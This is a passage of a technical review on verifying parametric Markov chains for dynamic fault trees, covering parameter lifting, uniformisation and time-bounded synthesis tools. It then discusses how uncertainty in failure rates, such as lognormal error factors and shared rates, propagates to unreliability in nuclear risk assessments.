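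The 2016 method requires probabilities that are polynomials, but the jump probabilities of a fault tree are ratios such as *m*/(*m* + *a*). A standard technique called uniformisation avoids these ratios. We choose a number Λ larger than the total exit rate of any state and let the chain take steps at rate Λ, some of which lead back to the same state. The probability of each jump is then its rate divided by Λ, which is a polynomial. The mean time to failure is the average number of steps to failure divided by Λ.

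We can try this on the system from the previous section whose mean time to failure falls and then rises. The target is again a mean time to failure of at least 0.5 time units. For *a* between 2 and 50, the true value never exceeds 0.36, so a program should reject the whole interval.

Lifting computes the upper bound with *a* = 50 while the monitor works, when a quick failure of A does no harm, and with *a* = 2 after the monitor has failed, when the system depends on A. This bound is 0.56, so the program can't reject the interval. Splitting the interval at *a* = 10 lowers the bound to 0.40 on each piece, so the program can reject both.

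### When one corner is enough

In both examples, the bound was loose because the extreme value of the parameter differed from state to state. If the same end of the interval is the extreme in every state, lifting gives the exact answer without any splits. It is then even simpler to solve the ordinary chain at one corner of the box. For the monitor, *m*/(*m* + *a*) rises with *m* and falls with *a*, so the worst corner of any box has the highest *m* and the lowest *a*.

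This shortcut requires a proof that the result is monotonic in each parameter. Static trees always have this property, but trees with order-dependent gates may not, so each one needs a check. *Are Parametric Markov Chains Monotonic?* (Spel, Junges and Katoen, 2019) proves that checking monotonicity is in general at least as hard as region verification, and therefore uses a quick test that can return "unknown".

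The test works backwards from the end states and ranks states by how likely they are to lead to failure. It then checks in each state whether raising the parameter shifts probability towards the more dangerous or the safer successors. If the direction is the same in every state, the parameter is monotonic.

In the monitor example, *stopped* is the safest state, followed by *watched*. *Unwatched* and *failed* rank equally because an unwatched system always fails eventually. Raising *m* only shifts probability from *stopped* to *unwatched*, so the probability of eventual failure rises with *m*. Raising *a* has the opposite effect in the *watched* state, and in the *unwatched* state it changes only how soon the system fails.

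Spel and colleagues' program detected monotonicity in all six sets of benchmarks that had it. For a network protocol with 102,404 states, the test took 3 seconds, whereas Storm could not compute the formula in four hours. Using monotonicity made partitioning up to ten times faster on two of the models. However, the models for which they report times had only one or two parameters.

Engelen, Pérez and Rao (2025), in *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains*, merge states that rank equally, meaning that they have the same probability of reaching the target for every valuation, as *unwatched* and *failed* do. They found that this speeds up both monotonicity checks and parameter lifting. Merging these two states would give the wrong mean time to failure, because an unwatched system still has some time left before it fails.

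### Model sizes and parameter counts

Quatmann and colleagues tested parameter lifting on models of protocols and circuits. The aim was to decide 95 per cent of the parameter space within an hour. The solver method, with a simple rule for choosing boxes, ran out of time on every benchmark they tried. These are some of the results for lifting:

| Model | States | Parameters | Boxes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
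| File-transfer protocol | 20,744 | 2 | 195 | 8 |
| File-transfer protocol, small version | 1,304 | 4 | 1,251,220 | 1,597 |
| File-transfer protocol | 20,744 | 4 | not finished | over 3,600 |
| Circuit | 865,592 | 2 | 360 | 735 |
| Anonymity protocol | 45,421,597 | 2 | 119 | 2,935 |

Merging equivalent states reduced the 45 million in the last row to only 120, so the circuit is a better test of size. Lifting handled all 865,592 of its states directly.

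Extra parameters were a bigger obstacle than extra states. If each parameter's interval must be split into ten pieces, two parameters require 100 boxes and four require 10,000. Tighter bounds would not have helped much. In a second experiment, Quatmann and colleagues divided the four-parameter space of the larger file-transfer model into 625 equal boxes, without splitting them further. Lifting decided 58.5 per cent of the boxes. Another 40.6 per cent contained both acceptable and unacceptable valuations, so no method could have accepted or rejected them whole. Loose bounds could explain at most the remaining 0.8 per cent.

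*Generalized Parameter Lifting* (Heck, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) extends the method. The new version puts an interval on each jump, whereas the original lists every combination of interval ends as a separate choice. This could matter for fault trees, where the starting state has a jump for nearly every component. In a test model with 22 parameters in a single state, the original method had to consider about four million combinations and took 126 seconds. With 23 parameters it ran out of memory. The new method handled 31 parameters in under a second.

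The new version can also merge successive jumps that depend on the same parameter before it computes bounds. For the coin, the two tosses become one jump with probability *p*(1 − *p*). The program then finds the exact range of this expression, 0.16 to 0.25, so it doesn't need to split the interval for *p*. On one benchmark with 100 parameters, the program had only one box to check after merging, which took about a second. Without merging, it could not solve a version with five parameters at the strictest setting.

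The method can run out of memory on models with far fewer than 100 parameters. It did so on a file-transfer model with four parameters and a few hundred states, and on a maze model with 15 parameters and about 50 states. Both failures were at the strictest setting, where the target was within 0.001 per cent of the best value that Heck and colleagues had found. With a margin of 10 per cent, both models took less than a second. On one circuit model, merging increased the time from 2 seconds to 519.

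Merging may help less with fault trees than it did with these benchmarks, because it needs stretches of the chain where every jump depends on just one parameter. In a fault tree with several unknown rates, the jumps out of most states depend on more than one.

Generalized parameter lifting also accepts parameters that can only be 0 or 1, which could represent a design choice such as whether to install a second monitor. Heck and colleagues tried this on a power-management model with 16 such choices and two unknown probabilities. Their program verified all 65,536 designs together in 0.62 seconds, while checking them one by one took 699 seconds.

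### Why the problem is hard

These methods sometimes fail on small models because feasibility is computationally hard. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen, Pérez and Winkler, 2020) proves that feasibility is exactly as hard as the existential theory of the reals, the problem of deciding whether any real numbers satisfy a given set of polynomial equations and inequalities. This problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and no one knows a fast method that works in all cases, but it can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

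*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of problems of this difficulty, reports that chains without loops are no easier in general. Fault trees without repair always produce such chains, so the lack of loops alone does not make them easy. However, the result concerns the hardest loop-free chains, and it does not establish that any fault tree produces one.

Verification is difficult because the same parameter can appear in several transitions. If every transition has its own independent interval, verification takes only polynomial time. Parameter lifting takes advantage of this by ignoring that states share parameters, but it then has to split the parameter region more. Feasibility takes polynomial time for any fixed number of parameters.

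Region verification is the reverse of feasibility, since a region passes if and only if it contains no valuation that misses the target. In practice, finding an acceptable valuation is often much easier than verifying a region, because one good guess is enough. Heck and colleagues point out that search methods can find such a valuation for models with thousands of parameters. If a search finds nothing, an acceptable valuation may still exist.

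## What can be computed for failure by a fixed deadline?

Safety requirements usually come with a deadline, such as the service life of a car. A deadline makes the problem harder in two ways. The solution function contains exponentials, so a solver for polynomial inequalities can't work with it directly. The most dangerous value of a rate can also lie between the ends of its range, so checking only the ends would miss it.

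### The monitor example with a deadline

In the monitor example, the system fails by time *t* if the component A fails by then and the monitor M failed before it. A fails by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−*at*), but some of these failures are safe because the monitor is still working. To find the probability of a safe failure, we look at whichever part fails first. This first failure occurs by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−(*a*+*m*)*t*), and it is A's with probability *a*/(*a* + *m*). Subtracting the safe failures gives

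unreliability = (1 − e^(−*at*)) − (*a*/(*a* + *m*)) · (1 − e^(−(*a*+*m*)*t*)).

As *t* grows, both exponentials vanish and the formula approaches *m*/(*m* + *a*), the eventual failure probability.

To see that the unreliability is not a rational function of *a*, we can subtract it from the eventual failure probability. The difference is the probability that the system fails dangerously, but only after the deadline:

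e^(−*at*) · (1 − (*a*/(*a* + *m*)) · e^(−*mt*)).

If the unreliability were a ratio of polynomials in *a*, this difference would be one too. But the difference shrinks exponentially as *a* grows, faster than any power of 1/*a*. A ratio of polynomials can't shrink that fast unless it is zero everywhere.

Suppose the monitor's failure rate is 0.0001 per hour and the mission time is 1,000 hours. The unreliability then depends on *a* as follows:

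| Failure rate of A (per hour) | Mean lifetime of A (hours) | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.0045 |
| 0.0018 | 556 | 0.029 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.001 |

A very reliable A seldom fails within 1,000 hours, and a very unreliable A almost always fails while the monitor still works. Unreliability is highest between these extremes, when A's mean lifetime is a little over half the mission time. If *a* is known only to lie between 0.00001 and 0.1, checking just the two ends underestimates the worst case, which is about 60 times the unreliability at the lower end and 29 times that at the upper end. Both ends meet a target of at most 1 per cent unreliability, but every rate between about 0.00024 and 0.0099 misses it.

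The lowest value of *a* was always the worst when there was no deadline. With a deadline, how soon the system fails also matters, so raising *a* makes the system safer in the watched state but more dangerous in the unwatched state. Checking one corner of the box is therefore no longer enough to find the worst case.

The unreliability of any fault tree without repair is a sum of exponentials like this one. The exponents come from the total exit rates of the states, here *a* and *a* + *m*. A chain with hundreds of states can have hundreds of different exponentials, so programs generally approximate the sum.

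### Uniformisation

Uniformisation, which the previous section used to avoid fractions, also handles deadlines. The chain takes steps at a fixed rate Λ, which is at least as high as the total exit rate of any state, so the number of steps by time *t* follows a Poisson distribution with mean Λ*t*. If *pₙ* is the probability that the system has failed within *n* steps, then

unreliability = the sum over all *n* of (probability of exactly *n* steps by time *t*) × *pₙ*.

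The probability of each jump is its rate divided by Λ, so every *pₙ* is a polynomial in the rates. In the monitor example, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are zero because a dangerous failure takes two jumps, and *p*₂ is *ma*/Λ². If Λ is fixed across the whole region, the Poisson probabilities are constants, and they contain all the exponentials.

The sum has infinitely many terms, but the program can stop after the term for *K* steps. The error is at most the probability that the chain takes more than *K* steps, because no *pₙ* exceeds one. This bound is known in advance and holds for every valuation in the region.

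With *a* = 0.0018 and Λ = 0.002 per hour, the chain takes two steps on average in 1,000 hours. Stopping after eight steps gives an unreliability of 0.02902, with a guaranteed error bound of 0.00024. The actual error is about 0.00001.

The number of terms depends on the fastest rate in the region. If *a* can be as high as 0.1 per hour, Λ must be at least 0.1001 and the chain takes about 100 steps on average. Keeping the error below one in a million then takes about 150 terms, and the polynomial's degree grows with the number of terms.

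### Checking a grid of values

*Approximate parameter synthesis for probabilistic time-bounded reachability* (Han, Katoen and Mereacre, 2008) presented the first method for finding acceptable rates under a deadline. Han's doctoral thesis, *Diagnosis, Synthesis and Analysis of Probabilistic Models* (2009), gives a fuller account and compares two versions of the method.

One version computes the polynomial and finds where it crosses the target. Han tried this on a storage system that checks for errors after some read and write operations. The system can recover from one error but fails if a second occurs before a check. The unknown parameter was the probability *r* of running a check after an operation. In one setting, the polynomial had degree up to 60 and coefficients between about minus ten million and plus ten million. Because such large terms have to cancel almost exactly, rounding errors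 made the computed failure probability negative for *r* below 0.08, even though the program stored numbers with extra precision.

The other version places a grid over the region instead of computing the polynomial. It substitutes the parameter values at each grid point into the chain and solves each resulting chain in the ordinary way. With two parameters, each grid cell has four corners. The program accepts a cell if all four corners meet the target and rejects it if none do. It splits any mixed cell into four and repeats the test until the cells reach a minimum size.

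This worked on the storage system, where the target was a failure probability of at most 0.75 per cent. Every value of *r* met this target for a deadline of 100 seconds, but *r* had to be at least about 0.1 for 200 seconds and 0.5 for 500 seconds.

However, the grid method can't prove that a region is safe, because a cell may contain bad values even if all its corners are good. In the monitor example, the corners of a cell from *a* = 0.00001 to *a* = 0.1 meet a target of 1 per cent, so the program would accept the whole cell, including rates where the unreliability is almost 3 per cent. A finer grid would reveal the problem, but the method provides no way to work out how fine the grid needs to be.

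### Guaranteed bounds for a whole box

In *Precise Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Biochemical Systems* (2014), Češka, Dannenberg and colleagues solved this problem by computing a lower and an upper bound for every box. They kept uniformisation but avoided the huge polynomial by choosing the extreme parameter values one step at a time.

The 2014 program works forwards from the starting state. Its 2016 successor, which Češka, Pilař and colleagues describe in *PRISM-PSY*, works backwards from the deadline, so a single calculation covers every possible starting state. For the upper bound, the 2016 program compares each state at every step with the states it can jump to. It uses the highest rate in the box for jumps to more dangerous states and the lowest rate for jumps to safer ones. For the lower bound, it makes the opposite choices.

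As with parameter lifting, the bounds can be loose because the same unknown rate may take different values in different states, and here also at different steps. In the monitor example with *a* between 0.00001 and 0.1, the upper bound uses *a* = 0.00001 while the monitor works and *a* = 0.1 after it has failed. This gives 0.094, about three times the true maximum of 0.029.

Splitting the interval tightens the bound. Suppose we want to prove that the unreliability is never above 5 per cent. Three pieces are enough:

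| Range of *a* (per hour) | Upper bound on unreliability |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.046 |
| 0.003 to 0.1 | 0.031 |

This proof covers every rate across four orders of magnitude, including the peak, which checking only the two ends would miss. The middle piece must be much narrower than the others, even on a logarithmic scale, because the true unreliability there is closest to the target. A target just above 2.9 per cent would need many more pieces around the peak.

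Češka and colleagues tested the 2014 version on biochemical models, where the rates come from imprecise measurements. One model described an epidemic among 100 people, and the task was to find the infection and recovery rates that maximise the probability of the epidemic ending between times 100 and 120. With only the infection rate unknown, the search took 16.5 seconds and used 9 boxes. With both rates unknown, it took 3.6 hours and used 5,817 boxes. The two intervals were wide, with upper ends 60 and 40 times their lower ends.

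Longer deadlines also increase computing time. Another model was of a molecular motor that walks along a DNA track. Using the version of the algorithm without sampling, computing the motor's lowest probability of reaching the correct end took 0.55 seconds for a deadline of 15 minutes and 214 seconds for 200 minutes.

### PRISM-PSY

The 2016 program, PRISM-PSY, is also faster than the 2014 version. It calculates the number of uniformisation steps separately for each box, based on the fastest rate in that box. This helps when a rate is very uncertain, because only the boxes with high rates need many steps. In the example above, Λ*t* is only 1.1 for the box with *a* up to 0.001, compared with 100 for the box that reaches 0.1. Calculating the steps this way can more than double the speed for large parameter spaces. The program can also process many states and boxes at once on a graphics card,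 which made it up to 31 times faster than the same algorithms run sequentially.

PRISM-PSY requires each rate to be either a constant or a sum of parameters multiplied by constants. Most rates in a fault tree have this form, such as 2*m* for two identical monitors or *r*/10 for a stored spare. An exception arises when a component with an unknown failure rate triggers another failure with an unknown probability, because the resulting rate is a product of two unknowns.

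Volk and colleagues suggested in 2016 that this approach could compute reliability at a given time, the one measure missing from their own fault tree method.

### Models that leave a choice open

Uniformisation with bounds applies to Markov chains, in which every transition is random. Some fault trees also leave a choice unspecified, such as which of two components fails first when one trigger causes both to fail. A Markov automaton can represent this because it has states with random delays and states with an immediate choice. In 2026, van de Glind, Volk and Willemse introduced a parametric version in *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability*, with a method for analysing them over a fixed time limit.

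Their method divides the mission time into many small steps of length δ and then applies parameter lifting. It has three sources of error:

1. **The time step.** The simplified model allows at most one random jump per step, so it can miss failures that need two jumps in quick succession. If λ is the highest total exit rate in the region, the resulting error is at most 1 − e^(−λ*t*)(1 + λδ)^(*t*/δ). This is the probability that a process with rate λ makes two or more jumps in at least one step.
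2. **The exponential.** The probability of staying in a state for one step is e^(−*x*), where *x* is the state's exit rate times δ. Parameter lifting can't handle this expression, so the program replaces it with polynomials from the Taylor series, which approximates a function by a sum of powers. The simplest pair is 1 − *x*, which is always too low, and 1 − *x* + *x*²/2, which is always too high. For *x* = 0.1, these give 0.9 and 0.905, and the true value is 0.9048.
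3. **Parameter lifting.** The same parameter may take different values in different states, as in the previous section. This error shrinks as the program splits the region.

The first two errors shrink only when the time step δ does. If they keep a box undecided, splitting the box won't help, so the program tries to detect this case and reduces δ instead. Van de Glind and colleagues found that the time step caused the largest approximation error and that reducing this error took most of the computing time.

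The open choices also mean that a target can be met in two senses: however the choices turn out, or if someone makes them well. In the stream benchmark, about 49 per cent of the region met the target in the first sense and 83 per cent in the second. The first sense is appropriate for a safety case in which nobody controls the order of simultaneous failures.

### Comparing the two methods

van de Glind and colleagues compared their program with PRISM-PSY on three Markov chains with two parameters each. They gave each program 15 minutes to decide as much of the region as possible:

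| Model | States | PRISM-PSY | Method of van de Glind and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| kanban | 4,600 | 99.9% in 67 seconds | 73.4% in 15 minutes |
| polling9 | 6,912 | 99.9% in 20 seconds | 89.1% in 15 minutes |
| tandem | 861 | not supported | over 80% in 15 minutes |

PRISM-PSY was much faster on the models that both programs could handle, mainly because it doesn't divide time into small steps. The newer program accepts models that PRISM-PSY can't, including automata with open choices and models whose rates contain products of different parameters. The tandem model, for instance, has an unknown branching probability.

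The formula for the time-step error explains the difference in speed. When the error is small, the number of time steps is roughly (λ*t*)² divided by twice the allowed error. The number of terms in uniformisation is roughly proportional to Λ*t* when Λ*t* is large. In the monitor example with *a* up to 0.1 per hour, keeping the error to 0.001 would take about five million time steps, whereas uniformisation needs fewer than 150 terms.

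The measured times show the same pattern. One benchmark has 187 states, a single unknown rate and a deadline of 5 time units. With a time-step error of 0.001, computing all the bounds for one region took:

| Range of the unknown rate | Seconds |
|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.12 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.53 |
| 1 to 10 | 3.4 |
| 1 to 20 | 12.4 |
| 19 to 20 | 12.5 |

The computation time depends on the highest rate and hardly at all on the width of the range. When the highest rate rose tenfold, from 2 to 20, the computation time rose about a hundredfold. Reducing the allowed error from 0.001 to 0.0001 made the calculation about ten times slower again.

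### How far the experiments reach

On the six Markov automata in the benchmark set, the program usually ran out of time before it had decided the target 99.99 per cent of the region. It left at most 2.2 per cent undecided on five of them and 35 per cent on the sixth.

The program also answered yes-or-no questions about whole regions quickly, often in less than a second. These times give little indication of how long it takes to prove a region safe, because whenever van de Glind and colleagues asked whether all valuations in a region met the target, the answer was no, and a single counterexample is enough to establish that.

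The benchmarks differ from a typical fault tree with poorly known rates. None of the listed models is a fault tree, although the paper mentions fault trees as an application. The models used for partitioning have only one or two parameters, and none of their unknown rates spans more than a factor of seven, whereas *a* in the monitor example spans a factor of 10,000.

The benchmark targets are also much less strict than those in safety engineering, with a lowest probability threshold of 1 per cent. For a small target, the allowed error must be even smaller, and the two methods then differ even more in how many steps they need. Suppose a system's parts are so reliable that the highest total exit rate multiplied by the mission time is 0.1, and the analyst can tolerate an error of one in ten million. The method of small time steps would need about 50,000 steps, but uniformisation can stop after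 four. Uniformisation, the older method, therefore looks like the better starting point for a fault tree with reliable components and no open choices.

Both methods take longer with more parameters. For a single region the increase is small. On a job-scheduling model, going from two parameters to five raised the computing time from 0.56 to 1.3 seconds. The main slowdown again comes from splitting, because the 2026 program halves every undecided region along each parameter, which makes 4 pieces with two parameters and 32 with five. An analyst who has a probability distribution over the rates can sample valuations instead, but then has no guarantee that the result holds at every point in the region.

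## How does uncertainty about rates become uncertainty about unreliability?

An analyst who has a probability distribution for each unknown rate can sample from these distributions to get a distribution for the unreliability. This is simple, but the result depends heavily on the chosen distributions and on whether identical components share a rate.

### The sampling procedure

The procedure has four steps:

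1. Choose a distribution for each parameter that represents what the analyst believes about its true value.
2. Draw one number from each distribution to get a valuation.
3. Put the valuation into the Markov chain and compute the unreliability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and sort the results. With 1,000 results, the 50th lowest estimates the 5th percentile and the 950th estimates the 95th.

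In the monitor example, suppose component A fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour and the mission lasts 1,000 hours. The analyst's best guess for the monitor's failure rate *m* is 0.0001 per hour, with a 5 per cent chance that *m* is below 0.00001 and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 0.001. One draw of *m* might be 0.0002, which gives an unreliability of 5.0 per cent, and the next might be 0.000025, which gives 0.66 per cent.

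Only *m* is uncertain here, and the unreliability always rises with it, so each percentile of *m* gives the same percentile of the unreliability. With a lognormal distribution for *m*, a large sample of the unreliability would approach a 5th percentile of 0.26 per cent, a median of 2.6 per cent, a 95th percentile of 20 per cent and a mean of 5.2 per cent. If *a* were uncertain instead, we could not convert its percentiles this way, because the unreliability rises and then falls as *a* increases.

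Solving the chain once, at the average value of *m*, gives an unreliability of 6.5 per cent, higher than the true mean of 5.2 per cent. Unreliability levels off as *m* grows, so very high draws raise the mean unreliability less than they raise the average of *m*. In other systems, solving at the average underestimates the mean unreliability.

Under Drouin and colleagues' guidance for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, analysts measure the precision of the estimated mean by its standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of draws. They increase the number of draws until this error is small or stops changing much. The guidance also recommends Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into equally likely slices and draws once from each, because this method needs far fewer draws. Badings and colleagues go further and derive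 guarantees from a finite sample, as the next section explains.

### Sampling rates and simulating failures

Engineers also use "Monte Carlo" for a different calculation, which simulates failures with fixed rates. In each run, the program draws a random failure time for each component and checks whether the system fails before the deadline. The fraction of runs in which the system fails by then estimates the unreliability for that one valuation.

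Budde and colleagues (2022) point out that simulating failures avoids storing the full state space. It also works for components that age. However, rare failures require many simulated histories. If the unreliability is one in a million, estimating it with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value takes about 100 million histories, and the program would have to simulate that many for every valuation. Solving the chain gives the unreliability for each valuation without this random error.

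One shortcut is to draw new rates for every simulated history. The fraction of histories that end in failure then estimates the mean unreliability correctly, but it doesn't separate the randomness of failures from uncertainty about the rates. In the example from the first section, where a system fails dangerously with a probability of either 1 or 50 per cent, this fraction is about a quarter, which doesn't show that there were two possibilities.

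The program needs to build the chain only once, because the tree determines the states and the jumps between them. A new valuation changes only the jumps' rates, as long as no rate becomes zero. The program can store each rate as an expression, such as 2*m*, and fill in the numbers for each draw. Storm takes 0.02 seconds to compute the mean time to failure of HECS, the NASA benchmark, so 10,000 valuations would take just over three minutes.

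### Lognormal distributions and error factors

Nuclear risk analysts usually give an uncertain rate a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the rate follows a normal distribution. This is convenient because the rate can't be negative, it can range over several orders of magnitude, and the whole distribution can be described by its median and its error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. In the monitor example, *m* had a median of 0.0001 and an error factor of 10.

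The mean of a lognormal distribution is always higher than its median. If σ is the standard deviation of the rate's natural logarithm, then

σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645 and mean / median = e^(σ²/2).

The gap grows quickly with the error factor:

| Error factor | Mean divided by median | Percentile at which the mean lies | Share of the mean that comes from the highest 5% of values |
|---|---|---|---|
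| 3 | 1.25 | 63rd | 16% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 76th | 40% |
| 100 | 50 | 92nd | 88% |

This matters because nuclear regulators generally compare the mean with the limit. Suppose a component's failure rate must be at most 10⁻⁴ per hour, and the analyst gives it a median of 10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 100. The component has a 79 per cent chance of meeting the limit, but its mean failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴, five times the limit. Above an error factor of about 224, the mean exceeds the 95th percentile.

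The NRC guidance gives several reasons for using the mean. It is simple, it fits standard decision theory, and the agency's safety goals were written with means in mind. The mean also partly reflects uncertainty, since a wider distribution around the same median has a higher mean. A 1997 staff paper found that the mean typically fell between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the results in nuclear risk assessments. For a single lognormal distribution, this range corresponds to error factors between about 6 and 16.

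With an error factor of 100, the mean depends almost entirely on the analyst's guess about extreme values, for which there are hardly any data. The mean is also hard to estimate by sampling, because half of it comes from the highest 0.26 per cent of values, and 1,000 ordinary random draws contain only two or three of these on average. A sample that misses them gives a mean that is much too low, with a misleadingly small standard error.

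### A mean or a median?

A databook often gives a single estimate and an error factor, and the analyst has to decide whether the estimate is a mean or a median. Le Duy, Vasseur and colleagues report in *Representation of parameter uncertainty with evidence theory in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2010) that an early American reactor study, WASH-1400, presented its estimates as medians, while a later one, NUREG-1150, recommended means. They also consider the lognormal distribution a somewhat arbitrary choice that analysts make largely out of habit.

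They tested the effect on a real decision at the French electricity company EDF. A pump in a backup cooling system had been out of service for 72 hours, and EDF wanted to know whether this had raised the risk of core damage by more than one in a million. The model was a static one with 28 uncertain parameters, and Le Duy and colleagues drew 50,000 samples under each reading:

| | Estimates read as means | Estimates read as medians |
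|---|---|---|
| Mean increase in risk | 0.22 in a million | 1.06 in a million |
| 95th percentile | 0.82 in a million | 4.0 in a million |
| Chance of exceeding the threshold | 3.8% | 19.9% |

The mean was well below the threshold under one reading and just above it under the other, although the databook and the plant were the same.

Reading the estimate as a mean also implies that, if the mean stays fixed, increasing the error factor lowers the median and eventually the 95th percentile. The 95th percentile is 2.4 times the mean at an error factor of 3 and peaks at 3.9 times the mean at an error factor of about 15. It then falls to 2.0 times the mean at an error factor of 100 and 0.15 times at 1,000. Assuming greater uncertainty can therefore make it easier to meet a target for the 95th percentile.

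Le Duy and colleagues report that two identical valves in parallel meet the limit for the pair with at least 95 per cent confidence, whatever the error factor, if the mean failure probability of each valve is at most 0.258 times the square root of that limit. This guarantee depends on the lognormal shape and doesn't hold if the estimate is a median instead of a mean. When it does hold, the decision-maker seems to have no reason to worry about the uncertainty.

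When failure data are scarce, the distribution often comes from experts. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) sets out ten steps, including training the experts, having them challenge each other's judgments in workshops, and combining their answers. The aim is to represent the range of views in the technical community. A careful process can make the median and error factor easier to defend, but the values beyond the 95th percentile still depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution.

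### When identical components share a rate

Suppose a system fails only if two identical components both fail. If each has failure rate λ and the mission time is *t*, each fails with probability about λ*t* when λ*t* is small, and both fail with probability about (λ*t*)².

Identical components share one unknown rate (see the first section), so each draw must use the same λ for both. The mean probability that both fail is therefore *t*² times the mean of λ². Drawing a separate rate for each component would instead give *t*² times the square of the mean of λ, which is lower by *t*² times the variance of λ.

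Apostolakis and Kaplan described this effect in *Pitfalls in Risk Calculations* (1981), and the NRC guidance bases part of its explanation on their paper. The 2017 revision of the guidance was the latest on the NRC website in August 2026.

Sharing a lognormal rate multiplies the mean probability that both components fail by e^(σ²), which is about 1.6 for an error factor of 3, 7 for an error factor of 10, and 2,500 for an error factor of 100. The same factors apply to a component with an identical cold spare, where the failure probability is about (λ*t*)²/2.

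These factors rely on the rare-event approximation, which replaces the true failure probability, 1 − e^(−λ*t*), with λ*t*. The approximation breaks down when the distribution includes very high rates, because λ*t* can then exceed one and a probability can't. If we use the exact probability and give λ*t* a median of 0.001, the factors become:

| Error factor | Rare-event approximation | Exact, with a median λ*t* of 0.001 |
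|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 17 |

With an error factor of 100, half of the mean of λ² comes from rates more than six million times the median. The factor of 2,500 is therefore accurate only if failures are still rare at such rates, which requires a median λ*t* well below 10⁻⁸. The exact factor of 17 is still large. The mean probability that both components fail is 0.84 per cent if they share a rate and 0.05 per cent if the calculation treats their rates as independent.

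The effect on a whole plant is usually smaller. In a 2008 report on uncertainty in nuclear risk assessments, the Electric Power Research Institute found that sharing rate estimates between components raised the total core damage frequency by less than 10 per cent in several sample models. The effect tends to be small when most combinations of failures do not involve the same rate twice and those that do contribute little to the risk. Plant-specific data also reduce the effect, because pumps in different systems then no longer depend on one common estimate.

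EPRI also calculated how much of the total risk could come from pairs of components with a shared rate before the effect of sharing exceeded 10 per cent. The limit was about 18 per cent of the risk for an error factor of 3, about 2 per cent for an error factor of 10, and much less than 1 per cent for an error factor of 30. Sharing can therefore matter a great deal for particular accidents, such as EPRI's example of two valves that rupture together and let reactor coolant escape.

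Ignoring a shared rate can also remove an important combination of failures from the model. Large nuclear models contain so many combinations that programs discard those with a frequency below some cutoff. The NRC guidance warns that a program that ignores shared rates can underestimate a combination's frequency and discard it before sampling begins.

In a dynamic fault tree, sharing a rate can also *reduce* uncertainty. In the monitor example, the eventual failure probability is *m*/(*m* + *a*). If the monitor and component A are identical devices, *m* equals *a* and the probability is exactly one half, however uncertain the rate is. If the analyst instead draws the two rates separately from the same lognormal distribution with an error factor of 10, the mean is still one half, but the 5th and 95th percentiles are 3.7 and 96.3 per cent. Almost all of this spread comes from the mistake of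 sampling the rates separately.

### When no distribution can be defended

Sometimes an analyst knows only that a rate lies between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻³ per hour. The probability that the rate is above 10⁻⁴ then depends on the distribution the analyst assumes. It is 90 per cent if every value in the interval is equally likely, but 33 per cent if every order of magnitude is equally likely. The data support neither assumption, and the two can lead to different decisions.

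The simplest alternative is to keep the interval and compute the lowest and highest unreliability it allows. The parameter synthesis methods in the previous two sections can bound these values for a whole box of rates. The analyst doesn't need to invent a distribution, and if the true rates lie in the box, the true unreliability lies within the bounds. However, the analyst can't tell from the bounds how plausible the worst case is. The analyst must also be sure of the ends of each interval, and experts are often least sure about extreme values.

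### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of lower and upper curves between which the true cumulative distribution may lie anywhere. A failure rate known only within an interval gives a p-box for the component's lifetime. For example, if the rate is between 0.001 and 0.01 per hour, the probability that the component fails within 100 hours is between 9.5 and 63 per cent. A p-box can also describe the analyst's beliefs about the rate itself.

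Li and colleagues illustrate p-boxes with a structure that fails when its load exceeds its strength. With exact values for the mean and standard deviation of both, the failure probability is 0.27 per cent. They then let both means and the strength's standard deviation vary by ±10 per cent, and the load's standard deviation by ±25 per cent. If load and strength follow normal distributions, the failure probability lies between 0.005 and 2.8 per cent. If the distributions can have any shape between the p-boxes' bounding curves, the range is only slightly wider, from 0.004 to 3.0 per cent.

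Li and colleagues consider this range too wide for the analysis to be meaningful. The width comes mainly from the uncertain means and standard deviations, not the p-box. Allowing any shape also admits distributions that make little physical sense. In a dynamic fault tree, it would admit non-exponential lifetimes, which an ordinary Markov chain with constant rates can't represent.

### Belief functions

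Dempster-Shafer theory lets an analyst assign probability to a whole interval without dividing it among the values inside. Suppose an expert puts 60 per cent on a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ per hour and 40 per cent on a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. The probability that the rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁵ is then between 60 and 100 per cent. The lower bound, called the *belief*, counts only intervals that lie entirely below this value, which here means the first. The upper bound, called the *plausibility*, also counts intervals that lie partly below it, so it includes the second.

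To apply these beliefs to a fault tree, the program combines one interval for each parameter into a box and finds the lowest and highest unreliability in that box. It repeats this for every combination of intervals, or for a sample of them. Five parameters with ten intervals each give 100,000 boxes. If the unreliability can both rise and fall within a box, the program must also search throughout each box for the extremes.

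Le Duy and colleagues applied belief functions to the EDF pump, giving equal standing to the mean and median readings of each estimate. The resulting chance of exceeding the threshold was between 0 and 27.8 per cent. They argue that this interval is a sounder basis for a decision because it doesn't depend on a lognormal distribution, but acknowledge that decision-makers are unfamiliar with such intervals and may find them harder to use.

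The interval also covers less of the uncertainty than it appears to, because Le Duy and colleagues limited each parameter to values between the estimate divided by the error factor and the estimate multiplied by it. They also averaged the two readings, so the bounds may not contain the results of both. For example, the belief functions give a median increase in risk of 0.11 to 0.41 in a million, but the lognormal calculation that reads the estimates as means gives 0.06.

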